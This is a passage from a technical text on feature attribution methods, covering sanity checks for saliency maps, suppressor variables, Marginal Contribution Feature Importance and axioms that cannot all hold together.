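The last column of the table averages (1, 0), which is not a defect in baseline Shapley. Suppose the lottery bank stores its results in a program that looks up each applicant by age, income and debt. The original decisions had no relation to these features, but the program uses them to find the right record. If it returns "rejected" for one applicant and "approved" for the baseline applicant, the difference in output comes entirely from their different features. Zero attributions would misdescribe the program and violate efficiency.

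A large neural network can do the same without a programmed lookup. If trained for long enough on shuffled labels, it learns the label of nearly every training example but does no better than guessing on new ones. Its attributions should then be non-zero for many inputs, because its output depends on them. The random-labels axiom is therefore reasonable for a measure that describes how features relate to labels in a dataset, but not for one that describes a model.

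What one can expect from attributions of a model is that they change when the model does.

### Shuffling labels and scrambling weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this expectation into two experiments in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A *saliency map* shows the attribution for an image as a picture, with each pixel coloured by its attribution. An *edge detector*, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness, uses no model and no training data, so it can't explain a model's prediction. But it outlines the bird in a photograph, just as a saliency map that looks like a good explanation of the label "bird" does.

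For the *data-randomisation test*, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network with the same architecture trained on the true labels, using the same test images for both. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

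The *model-randomisation test* keeps the data and replaces a trained network's weights with random ones. The cascading version starts with the layer nearest the output and works down to the input, computing a new map after each step. For Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, this took 17 steps. The independent version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

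They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- the rank correlation of the pixels' attributions, with signs;
- the rank correlation of their absolute values;
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps;
- the correlation of histograms that record the directions of edges in the maps (HOG).

To find out what a low value looks like, they compared the maps of 50 ImageNet pictures with pure noise. For gradients, integrated gradients and gradient × input, the average similarity was within 0.005 of zero on all four measures.

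| Method | How it computes a map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class score for each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Regions of the last convolutional layer that raise the class score | Passed |
| Guided back-propagation | Gradient, with negative signals discarded at each ReLU | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | The product of GradCAM and guided back-propagation | Failed |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Slopes multiplied by pixel values | Signs changed, outlines remained |

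The failures were clearest with random weights. In one example, guided back-propagation produced practically the same map for a network trained to estimate a child's age from a skeletal X-ray as for a network with completely random weights. With shuffled labels, its maps changed somewhat but still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them as explanations.

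Neither experiment tests the random-labels axiom. A rule that returns zero for every pixel satisfies the axiom but fails both experiments, because its output never changes. Conditional Shapley fails the axiom, and its attributions in the three-point table also stay the same when the other two points exchange labels. This happens in every table where all feature values are unique, because the attributions then depend only on the explained point's label and the average label, and shuffling the other labels changes neither. MIM's attributions change from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) after the exchange, but their absolute values stay the same.

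The experiments also lack the exact criterion that an axiom has. Adebayo and colleagues did not set a cut-off for how much a map has to change, and they call the tests sanity checks to perform before using a method. Passing both experiments is a low minimum requirement. Random noise with an average of zero passes them, because a new draw of noise never resembles the last one, and it also satisfies the random-labels axiom.

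### Why integrated gradients kept its outlines

For integrated gradients, the signed rank correlation fell almost to zero as soon as the top layers were random, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high. The outline of the bird also remained visible through several steps of randomization.

Most of this comes from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for black pixels whether or not the network is trained. Suppose 80% of an image is black and the rest is white, and two networks have unrelated gradients. The sizes of their attributions are unrelated within the white part, but all the black pixels tie at the bottom of both rankings, and this alone gives a rank correlation of about 0.98 between the absolute values. The signed correlation is zero, because positive and negative attributions are equally likely in the white part. The comparison with pure noise doesn't reveal this, because noise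 isn't multiplied by the image.

Adebayo and colleagues give the same diagnosis for sparse images. They also work out the case of a linear model with weights w, where integrated gradients is simply (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · wᵢ, so random weights return a noisy copy of the input. (They print half this value, which would break completeness.)

In a 2018 workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo and colleagues reported that explanations are similar for random and trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, responded the same year in *A Note about*. They randomised a digit classifier layer by layer and printed the sum of the raw attributions under each map. By completeness, this sum approximates the difference in class score between the image and a black one. The usual display rescales every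 map to the same range, so a map looks the same even if all its attributions shrink to a hundredth of their former size.

Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge in the later paper that rescaling hides the sum, but argue that this doesn't change how people perceive the pictures. Both sides seem right. The numbers that integrated gradients returns depend on the weights, so the method is sensitive to the model, but someone who sees only a rescaled map without signs can still mistake a random network's explanation for a real one. The remedy is to show the signs and the total, and perhaps to compute correlations without the pixels that are zero by construction.

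### Is the task to blame?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. An MNIST picture contains one digit on an empty background, so a trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network will also respond mostly to it. Similar maps may then be correct for both networks and provide no evidence about the attribution method. ImageNet pictures often have a similar problem because they show one object in the middle of the frame.

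They describe this as *confounding*, a term from causal inference. The task determines what the network learns, and it also determines which images the test uses. To isolate the effect of the network on the map of a given image x, they average over the tasks in which x could occur:

Λ(x) = Σ over tasks t of [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(t | x),

where S is the saliency map, M_t is a network trained on task t and M′ is an untrained one. Adebayo and colleagues used only standard tasks. If the maps differ on other tasks, the network does affect them.

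Yona and Greenfeld therefore constructed tasks where a trained network has to ignore part of its input. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which pictures were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy. They also put pairs of ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to classify one of the two, which it did with about 77% accuracy.

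On these tasks, guided back-propagation did as well as the plain gradient. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label, whereas its maps for an untrained network highlighted both objects. This disproves the strong claim that guided back-propagation is independent of the model. It is weaker evidence that the method is useful, because Yona and Greenfeld judge example maps by eye and do not measure their similarity. They test only random weights, not shuffled labels. A method can also pass their criterion if its maps depend on the model in a single suitable task, even if they never do in the tasks its users have. Yona and Greenfeld concede that the criterion may be too weak to separate the existing methods.

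The original test already separates few methods in some settings. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) randomised all the weights of a small network trained on synthetic images, and every method it compared passed.

### Large activations survive random weights

Binder and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the cascade itself. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, summarise the paper as finding that these checks rank attribution methods differently from tests of *faithfulness*, which hide the highest-scoring pixels and measure how much the prediction changes. Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising from the top down largely preserves the scale of activations, so units that were strongly active before still make large contributions.

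Suppose two units have activations of 10 and 1, and we draw their weights to the output independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The unit with activation 10 makes the larger contribution in absolute value in about 94% of draws. An attribution method that reports contributions correctly will therefore keep highlighting the part of the image that activates this unit. This counts against the method in the test, even though the randomised network does depend most on that part.

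This objection is strongest early in the cascade, when the lower layers still have their trained weights. It is weaker once all the weights are random, and it can't justify a map that is practically identical to the original at that point.

### Why guided back-propagation repaints the input

Zheng and colleagues explain why these maps change so little. Their theory covers guided back-propagation and three other methods, including a common variant of LRP. All four discard negative terms as they work back from the output to the pixels.

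In a network with one hidden layer and random weights, each hidden unit has a weight vector w, and its ReLU is active only if the angle between w and the input x is less than 90 degrees. The plain gradient adds up the weight vectors of the active units, each multiplied by the unit's output weight. About half of those output weights are negative, so the terms mostly cancel. Guided back-propagation keeps only the active units with positive output weights. Their weight vectors all lie within 90 degrees of x, so the components perpendicular to x cancel and the components along x add up. In two dimensions, the average of unit vectors spread evenly over the half-plane centred on x has a length of 0.64 and points exactly towards x.

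With enough hidden units, the map therefore becomes a copy of the input, apart from its overall scale. Zheng and colleagues prove this for networks with one hidden layer and any weight distribution that is centred on zero and favours no direction. An earlier proof by Nie and colleagues covered only guided back-propagation and assumed normally distributed weights. The theory fits the X-ray example, in which the map still showed the bones even though the network had learned nothing about ages.

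Zheng and colleagues conclude that such maps represent the input information the network uses, rather than a score for each pixel. This may be a helpful way to read them, but the maps then no longer serve their original purpose, because a copy of the X-ray doesn't tell a doctor which bones affected the estimate.

### What researchers do with the tests now

Zheng and colleagues list three kinds of improvement others have proposed: changing how the maps are processed before comparing them, choosing more suitable tasks, and averaging over samples to reduce noise. They point out that none of this work offers a theoretical analysis of why the changes help.

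The cascade has become a routine check for new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image classifier designed to show the contribution of each patch. The maps changed a lot when the weights were random, by both rank correlation and ordinary correlation, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That inference goes too far, because a map can react to the weights and still highlight the wrong regions, as the random noise example shows.

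Guided back-propagation still appears in benchmarks, although it fails the test. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, include it in a comparison of attribution methods on VGG16, an older image classifier, using images in which the objects' positions are known. One score measures how much of the attribution falls on the object, and the *pointing game* checks whether the highest-scoring pixel is on the object.

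| Method | Attribution on the object | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Guided back-propagation, best layer for each score | 0.632 | 0.887 |
| LRP, best layer for each score | 0.615 | 0.680 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.554 | 0.797 |
| Random map | 0.425 | 0.458 |

Only Zimmermann and Loho's own methods beat guided back-propagation on these scores. The comparison slightly favours guided back-propagation, because they chose the layer for it and for LRP but computed integrated gradients at the input. The result is consistent with Adebayo and colleagues' findings, because a method that redraws the input will highlight an object that stands out from its background, whatever the network has learned. Including an edge detector in the table would have been informative.

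Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, apply the idea to the metrics researchers use to judge explanations. Each explanation is a short description of what activates a single unit in a network, such as "pets". A metric compares the unit's activations with labels that record which inputs contain pets. Oikarinen and colleagues deleted half of these labels at random, or added wrong ones, and checked whether the score dropped. Only five of 18 metrics passed both checks. Recall, for example, gives the description "animal" a perfect score for a unit that responds only to cats and dogs, because every input that activates the unit contains an animal.

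This design improves on the original saliency tests by requiring a worse description to get a lower score, whereas those tests accept any change. Oikarinen and colleagues also state that passing is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable metric.

### Is this influence larger than chance would produce?

Adebayo and colleagues took the idea for their data-randomisation test from statistical randomisation tests, but its purpose differs from that of a *permutation significance test*. Their test evaluates an attribution method by comparing its attributions for a network trained on real labels with those for one trained on shuffled labels. A permutation significance test takes the importance measure as given and checks whether one feature's score in one dataset is larger than chance would produce. The analyst shuffles the labels many times, recomputes the score each time, and counts how often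 a shuffled score is at least as high as the real one.

Suppose income is the only feature and an approved applicant has ten neighbours. Five earn one unit more than she does and were all approved, and five earn one unit less and were all rejected. MIM gives income an influence of 10. There are 252 ways to distribute five approvals and five rejections among the neighbours, and only the actual one gives an influence that high, so random labels would produce it with probability 1/252, or 0.4%. If one of the higher earners had been rejected and one of the lower earners approved, the influence would be 6. Random labels would give at least 6 in 26 of the 252 cases, or 10%, so an influence of 6 is much weaker evidence.

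A significance test also handles the unfair coin. At the bank that approves everyone, shuffling the labels changes nothing, so the poorest applicant's influence is 1.5 in every shuffle and is no evidence of an effect. The test also works for measures that are never negative, because it compares the score with the shuffled scores instead of with zero. This check was missing for the Google adverts, where a typical score of 0.03 was about what chance would produce, and for the Chicago risk scores, where the way race is coded pushes its influence in a predictable direction.

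The test doesn't work for a measure that ignores the other labels. For example, conditional Shapley, computed from a table with unique feature values, returns the same attributions in every shuffle, so the test never finds a feature significant. For a neural network, each shuffle requires training a new network. If that network memorises the shuffled labels, its attributions may be as large as the original's, and the test can then miss a real effect.

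A significant result means that the labels are related to the features in some way, because shuffling the labels breaks their relation to every feature at once. It doesn't show that the feature being tested is responsible. If postcode is correlated with income and the bank looks only at income, postcode will probably pass as well. With many features, some will also pass by luck. In the experiment with photographs of faces, a threshold of 5% would mark about 115 of the 2,304 pixels as significant even if the labels were unrelated to the pictures.

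## Should a feature count because the model uses it or because it predicts the outcome?

Suppose two genes always have the same activity, and a model that predicts a disease uses only one of them. An engineer debugging the model needs to know which gene it uses. A scientist studying the disease has no reason to prefer either gene, because both are equally informative about the disease. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes the engineer's task as explaining the model and the scientist's as explaining the data.

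The two tasks suggest different axioms. The engineer needs the dummy axiom for functions, because a gene that the model ignores should get zero. The scientist would rather require that identical features get equal scores and that a feature unrelated to the disease gets zero. The random-labels axiom has a similar purpose but covers only the case where the labels are unrelated to every feature. The harder case is a dataset in which one feature is unrelated to the outcome on its own but still helps to predict it.

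### A thermometer in a cold room

A hospital wants to know y, the difference between a patient's temperature and normal. The temperature of the room distorts the thermometer, so the reading is x₁ = y + n, where n is the error. A second sensor measures the error, so x₂ = n. Assume that y and n are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and equal variance. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers y exactly.

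On its own, x₂ is useless for detecting a fever, because the room has nothing to do with the patient. It is what statisticians call a *suppressor variable*, a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) gives the example of background areas in a photograph that reveal the lighting conditions.

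With a baseline of zero, baseline Shapley gives y + n to x₁ and −n to x₂. If a patient is one degree above normal and a cold room lowers the reading by one degree, the thermometer shows a normal temperature, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂, the room sensor, gets the whole attribution of 1. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions because the model is linear.

Conditional Shapley also credits the sensor. Since y and n have equal variance, the best estimate of y from the reading alone is half the reading, so v({1}) = (y + n)/2. The sensor alone gives no information, so v({2}) = 0, and both together give y. The attribution of x₂ is therefore

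½ · 0 + ½ · [y − (y + n)/2] = (y − n)/4,

and x₁ gets the remaining (3y + n)/4. For the patient in the cold room, each feature gets 1/2. Unlike the copied coin, the room sensor is a feature that the model uses, but its attribution now depends on the patient's temperature, about which the sensor carries no information.

### Requiring an association with the outcome

Haufe and colleagues used a similar example in 2014 to show that the weights of a linear model can mislead. Members of the group later proposed a general requirement that a feature must be statistically associated with the outcome to count as important. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls this the *statistical association property*. The property is only a necessary condition, so it doesn't determine how much credit an associated feature should get.

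One argument for the requirement is that people who hear that a feature is important usually assume it is related to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* adds that explanations are supposed to reveal confounders, such as a watermark that happens to appear mostly on pictures of one class. A method that can't distinguish associated features from suppressors doesn't help find them. Treating a suppressor as important can also lead to useless advice. If x₂ is the room's temperature, for example, changing it changes the model's output but doesn't cure a fever.

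*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives what many popular methods return on a small classification problem. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature x₁ is the label plus noise, and x₂, the suppressor, is pure noise that has correlation c with the noise in x₁. If the two noise terms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best classifier weights the features in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂. With c = 0.8, s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's in absolute value, so keeping only the features with the largest weights doesn't exclude the suppressor.

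| Methods that credit the suppressor | Methods that give it zero |
|---|---|
| Gradients, integrated gradients and LIME | The covariance of a feature with the model's output |
| Marginal and conditional Shapley | The average output for a given value of the feature |
| Permutation importance (the loss of accuracy when one feature's values are shuffled) | How much that average varies with the feature |
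| The nearest input with a different prediction | |

(The formula that Wilming and colleagues print for integrated gradients is wrong, because it contains squares of the features. The correct value, weight times distance from the baseline, is also non-zero for the suppressor unless x₂ equals its baseline value.)

The methods in the right-hand column all consider each feature on its own, and a suppressor on its own carries no information about the outcome. Wilming and colleagues think the successful methods succeed because they use the statistics of the training data, but conditional Shapley also uses those statistics and fails.

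The same analysis casts doubt on the faithfulness tests mentioned earlier. Hiding a suppressor makes predictions worse, so these tests favour methods that assign it importance. *Feature salience* (2026) concludes that such tests are unsuitable for judging whether an explanation can reveal a model's reliance on shortcuts.

### The model does need the room sensor

The best prediction from the thermometer alone explains half the variance of y, while the model that also uses the room sensor explains all of it. A hospital that removed the sensor because an explanation gave it a score of zero would make its predictions much worse. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group, accepts that suppressors can significantly reduce a model's error but maintains that they still don't explain how the inputs relate to the outcome.

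The sensor can get zero only if we give up at least one of three of the engineer's axioms. Linearity requires the attributions for x₁ − x₂ to be the sums of those for x₁ and those for −x₂. The dummy axiom gives x₂ nothing for the first term, and efficiency gives it −n for the second.

The association requirement can also miss features that matter in the data. Suppose a hall light is on when exactly one of two switches is up. If people set the switches at random, knowing the position of one doesn't help to predict whether the light is on. Neither switch is associated with the light, so both are unimportant under the requirement, although together they determine whether it is on. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes this objection in general terms, noting that interactions can create information that no variable provides on its own.

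One might hope to find a rule that credits the switches and not the room sensor. A rule of this kind is possible for those two examples, but a small change makes the problem insoluble. Let y be a secret message of one bit, x₂ a random key of one bit, and x₁ the encrypted message, which equals y if the key is 0 and its opposite if the key is 1. The key is a suppressor, because it has no relation to the message but we need it to read x₁. The possible rows are:

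| x₁ | x₂ | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four are equally likely. The table for the hall light is identical, with the switches as x₁ and x₂ and the light as y. The second switch helps cause the light and the key has no effect on the message, but any rule that uses only the data must give them the same score.

The difference between them is causal. *cc-Shapley* describes suppression as a form of *collider bias*. A collider is a variable that two others influence, as the patient's temperature and the room's temperature influence a thermometer reading. Once we know a collider's value, knowing one of its causes helps us infer the other. If the thermometer shows a normal temperature in a cold room, the patient must have a fever. *Feature salience* argues that goals such as detecting shortcuts require knowledge of these causal roles, which current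 attribution methods cannot provide.

### Scoring a feature by its largest gain

Catav and colleagues worried instead that Shapley values, when used to explain data, penalise features for being correlated. They start from the *predictive power* ν(S) of a set of features S, which is how much better the best model using only those features predicts the outcome than the best constant guess does. Each set can have its own model, so the result doesn't depend on which features one particular model happened to use. Predictive power is zero for the empty set and never falls when features are added.

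They require three things of a feature's importance:

- **Marginal contribution:** a feature's importance is at least the predictive power that we lose by removing it from the full set, ν(F) − ν(F∖{i}), where F contains all features.
- **Elimination:** removing other features from the dataset never raises a feature's importance.
- **Minimalism:** no rule that satisfies the other two axioms gives any feature a lower score.

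The only rule that satisfies all three is *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (MCI), the largest gain that a feature brings to any set:

MCIᵢ = max over all sets S of [ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S)].

The appendix of the first version, *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020), proves this by induction, but a direct argument is enough. Let S be the set to which feature i brings its largest gain, and remove every feature that is neither i nor in S. The marginal contribution axiom implies that i's importance in the smaller dataset is at least this gain. The elimination axiom implies that its importance in the full dataset is at least as high. So any rule that satisfies these two axioms gives at least the MCI score. MCI satisfies both, so it is the smallest such score, as the minimalism axiom requires.

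The elimination axiom has a plausible motive. A switch looks useless until we learn about the other one, so more context can reveal that a feature matters, and Catav and colleagues hold that more context should never lower a feature's score. Minimalism only selects the lowest score that the first two axioms allow, since they also permit twice the MCI score, or MCI plus one. Preferring a higher score for some features therefore violates no principle about what importance is.

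### Copies of one feature

MCI and the Shapley value differ most clearly when a dataset has k copies of one informative feature. Any set that contains at least one copy has a predictive power of 1, and all other sets have 0. In each order, the first copy added gets the whole 1, so averaging over orders gives each copy a Shapley value of 1/k. Under MCI, each copy gets 1, because each adds 1 to the empty set. *Ablation*, which measures the loss from removing a single feature, gives every copy 0 if there are two or more.

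Copying a feature can reverse a Shapley ranking. In an example adapted from Catav and colleagues, borrowers repay if and only if they have a steady job and either a clean record or a guarantor. Half of all borrowers have each feature, independently of the others. We measure predictive power by mutual information, the number of bits by which the features reduce our uncertainty about repayment. The Shapley values are 0.65 for the job and 0.15 for each of the other two. Now suppose the analyst gets the job status from four sources and includes all four identical columns. Each column gets 0.15, while the record and the guarantor rise to 0.18 and become the most important features. Under MCI, the job scores 0.75 and the others 0.25 each, however many copies there are.

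This is a practical problem for scientists. A biologist who suspects that a chemical pathway causes a disease will measure many substances from that pathway. Their levels will probably be correlated, and under the Shapley value each additional measurement can make the others look less important.

In one simulation by Catav and colleagues, the outcome was 3A + 2B + C, and the dataset contained twelve noisy copies of A, four of B and one of C. MCI correctly ranked the copies of A first and C last, while Shapley values reversed the order. The rank correlations with the correct order were 0.68 for MCI and −0.68 for Shapley values, which are close to the limits because the correct order has so many ties.

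In this simulation, scoring each feature by how well it predicts the outcome on its own gave the same ranking as MCI. This method failed in another simulation, where the outcome was the sign of the product of three features, so no feature was informative by itself. MCI identified all three, and it was the only method that did not downgrade one of them when the team added two noisy copies of that feature.

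Catav and colleagues also used gene activity data from 571 breast cancer patients, with ten genes known to be related to the disease and 40 chosen at random. MCI ranked the known genes higher than the Shapley value did, scoring 0.85 against 0.70 for the top five, where 1 is a perfect ranking. When the team replaced the 40 random genes with others, the order of the ten known genes hardly changed under MCI but changed considerably under the Shapley value. In the 2020 version, they copied the top gene three times, and the gene that had ranked third under the Shapley value moved to first.

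However, scoring each gene alone did exactly as well as MCI for the top three, five and ten genes, and only slightly worse for the top 20. Single-gene scoring also takes much less computation, and its scores can't change when other genes are added or removed. The case for using MCI instead therefore depends on interactions between features, and so far the evidence for it comes from simulations.

### What is lost when scores don't add up

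MCI satisfies the dummy and symmetry axioms but not efficiency. The scores of the features in any set add up to at least the set's predictive power and often much more, as with the k copies, whose scores total k. A scientist therefore can't use MCI to report that a gene accounts for 40% of what is predictable, or add the scores of several genes to find what they contribute together.

Three datasets have two features each. In the last one, the outcome consists of two separate yes-or-no answers, and each feature determines one of them.

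| Dataset | Power of one feature | Power of both | Shapley values | MCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 1 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| Two switches | 0 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| Two separate answers | 1 | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

MCI gives the same scores in all three cases, but someone who has to pay for each measurement should buy only one of the copies, and either both switches or neither. The Shapley value also gives copies and switches the same scores, though its scores differ in the case where two features are worth twice as much as one. Catav and colleagues suggest also reporting the *context* of each score, which is the set to which the feature brings its largest gain. The context is the other switch for a switch and the empty set for a copy, so reporting it restores some of the missing information.

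Taking the largest gain also makes MCI sensitive to noise. In practice, each ν(S) is estimated from limited data, and adding a useless feature will raise the estimate for some set by chance. With 20 features, MCI takes the largest of 524,288 estimated gains, so a useless feature will nearly always get a positive score.

### Unrelated features again

MCI was designed to explain data, but it credits the room sensor. If we measure predictive power by the share of variance explained, the thermometer alone has a power of 1/2, the sensor alone has 0, and the two together have 1. The sensor's MCI score is therefore 1/2, and the thermometer's is 1.

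Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2022) try to correct this in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*. They keep the elimination axiom and require that adding redundant features not change any existing score. Their *blood relation* axiom requires a feature to have a positive score if and only if the feature influences the outcome, the outcome influences the feature, or the two have a common cause. The thermometer is a blood relation of the patient's temperature, but the room sensor is not.

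Their method removes a feature's influence from the other features, then measures how much predictive power the feature adds to what remains. To score the room sensor, we remove its influence from the thermometer reading. This leaves y itself, so adding the sensor gains nothing and its score is 0. To score the thermometer, we remove the part of x₂ that the reading predicts. This leaves (n − y)/2, which explains half the variance of y, and adding the reading explains the other half.

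Janssen and colleagues prove that the method satisfies all three axioms if the variables are normally distributed, the measure of predictive power is mutual information, and every causal connection produces a statistical association. The last condition does not hold in the hall light and encrypted message examples. The method gives both switches a score of 1, so it also gives the encryption key a score of 1, even though the key is not a blood relation of the message.

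In their test on the breast cancer data, they shuffled the values of the 40 random genes to break any relation to the disease. MCI still gave all 40 a positive median score over 200 runs. The better version of the new method gave exactly zero to 39 of them and the other version to 31, and both versions credited all ten known genes. The new method was also faster, handling about 4,000 features in an hour compared with 130 for a simplified version of MCI, but its scores varied far more from run to run.

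### Can one score serve both purposes?

Scientists often train a model and then interpret its attributions as facts about the world. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) states the assumption behind this as an axiom called *data–model consistency*. The axiom requires that if a model predicts the outcome perfectly, each feature has the same importance for the model as for the data.

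They prove that this consistency requirement conflicts with the dummy axiom. Suppose a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches, and height alone determines the outcome. One model uses only the centimetres and another only the inches, and both predict perfectly. By the dummy axiom, inches get zero importance in the first model, so by consistency they get zero in the data. The same argument applied to the second model gives centimetres zero, so neither measure of height has any importance in the data, even though height determines the outcome.

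Harel and colleagues present this as a conflict with SHAP, but it applies to marginal Shapley and not to conditional Shapley. Conditional Shapley gives the same attributions to any two models that agree on the real data, but it can credit features that a model ignores. When the data has duplicate features, a method therefore cannot both satisfy the dummy axiom for functions and give the same attributions to models that agree on the data.

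Their other theorem relates importance scores for single cases to those for the whole dataset. They argue that it would be confusing if age were crucial to a bank's decisions overall but irrelevant for every applicant. They therefore require that if the predictive power of each set of features for the whole dataset is the average of its values for the individual cases, the importance scores must be averages too. The Shapley value satisfies this because it is linear, but MCI doesn't because it takes a maximum. In their counterexample, whose arithmetic needs correcting, the scores for the two individual cases average (1, 1.5), while the scores for the whole dataset are (0.5, 1).

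The violation is less serious than the age example suggests. The largest gain in an average can't exceed the average of the largest gains, so the overall MCI score can be lower than the average of the scores for individual cases, but never higher. A feature that is irrelevant in every case is therefore also irrelevant overall.

### Making redundancy an axiom

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, a February 2026 preprint by Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, proposes four axioms for reliable explanations, one of which concerns redundant features. It compares two sets of attributions when feature x₂ is nearly a copy of x₁. The first set is computed with both features, and the entry for x₂ is then deleted. The second is computed after merging the two features into one. The axiom requires the two sets to converge as x₂ approaches an exact copy of x₁. Sengupta and colleagues find that SHAP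 violates this axiom, as do gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients.

Let f = x₁ + x₂, with both features equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. Baseline Shapley gives (1, 1), and deleting the second entry leaves 1. If the merged feature has the value 2 and the output stays the same, it gets 2. The gap of 1 is the attribution we deleted. Any efficient rule has such a gap unless the deleted feature's attribution was zero. We could have deleted either copy, so both attributions would have to be zero, but under efficiency they must sum to 2. Adding the two entries instead of deleting one would close the gap. The violation therefore comes from efficiency and the way the axiom merges features, and I don't think it reveals a separate defect in SHAP.

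MCI satisfies the corresponding condition for datasets, because deleting a copy leaves every other score unchanged. But this kind of consistency is easy to achieve. A rule that always returns zero satisfies the redundancy axiom and gets a perfect score on the reliability index that Sengupta and colleagues derive from their axioms. They intend the index to complement checks of correctness.

Researchers also disagree on what it means to treat a copy consistently. *MCIR* (2026) measures the information that a feature provides beyond its neighbours, so a redundant copy gets zero where MCI gives it the full value. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that neither choice is a distortion in itself. Discounting a copy makes sense for someone who wants to know what each feature contributes uniquely, but not for someone who wants to know which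 features are useful predictors. But if we measure each of two copies against the other, both get zero and the explanation omits the information they share. *MCIR* acknowledges that choosing one copy to represent the pair requires an asymmetric rule or outside knowledge, and mentions giving the whole group a single score as an alternative.

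## Which reasonable axioms cannot hold together?

The example of the two height measures shows that the dummy axiom can conflict with giving equal attributions to models that agree on the data. Axioms that look harmless individually often conflict like this. For example, additivity forces every influence in a full table to be zero, and efficiency prevents influences from averaging zero when labels are random.

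Axioms apply to every case, so a single case in which they require contradictory results proves that no rule satisfies them all. Without a baseline, efficiency requires the attributions to add up to the output itself, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, report that this leads to a contradiction. Suppose a bank gives every applicant a score of 0.6. No feature ever changes the score, so the dummy axiom requires every attribution to be zero, but efficiency requires them to add up to 0.6.

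We can avoid the contradiction by weakening an axiom, for example by measuring the output relative to a baseline, as efficiency normally does. We can also keep both axioms but allow fewer models, such as only linear scores without a constant term. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value then gives attributions that satisfy both axioms. Or we can add entries to the explanation beyond the one number per feature, such as a separate entry for the constant 0.6. The proof gives no reason to prefer one of these changes over another.

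Taimeskhanov and Garreau prefer to keep only linearity. They consider efficiency and dummy too restrictive, because together they determine the attributions for any model that uses a single feature. That feature must get the whole difference from the baseline. They instead choose attributions for very simple functions, which equal 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 outside it, and build the attributions for other models from these. Linearity alone excludes very little, so the disagreement about axioms becomes a disagreement about which attributions to choose for the box functions.

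Another response is to change what the attributions explain. *The Attribution Impossibility* deals with features that nearly duplicate each other. The same method may rank these features differently for equally good models, so the paper proposes combining the attributions from several models. Height in centimetres and height in inches could then tie, but the tie would describe the group of models rather than the one the bank uses.

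### Ten axioms for explaining a label from a sample

*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) works out a system of such conflicts for dataset-based explainers. These explainers return sets of feature values instead of numbers. For example, the explanation {guarantor = yes} for a loan means that having a guarantor is sufficient for getting the loan, as far as the sample shows.

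Write D for the sample, c(x) for the label of x, and L(x, D) for the set of explanations that x gets. Eight of their ten axioms are:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols, for every E in L(x, D) where E appears |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | An explanation uses only the point's own values | E ⊆ x |
| Validity | No point in the sample fits the explanation but has another label | If y ∈ D and E ⊆ y, then c(y) = c(x) |
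| Success | Every point gets an explanation | L(x, D) ≠ ∅ |
| Coherence | No possible input fits explanations of two different labels | If c(x) ≠ c(x′) and E′ ∈ L(x′, D), then E and E′ give some feature different values |
| Irreducibility | An explanation contains no superfluous value | For every value l in E, some y ∈ D has E∖{l} ⊆ y and c(y) ≠ c(x) |
| Completeness | The explainer omits no valid explanation | If F ⊆ x and F ∉ L(x, D), some y ∈ D has F ⊆ y and c(y) ≠ c(x) |
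| Monotonicity | More data never removes an explanation | If D ⊆ D′, then L(x, D) ⊆ L(x, D′) |
| Counter-monotonicity | More data never adds an explanation | If D ⊆ D′, then L(x, D′) ⊆ L(x, D) |

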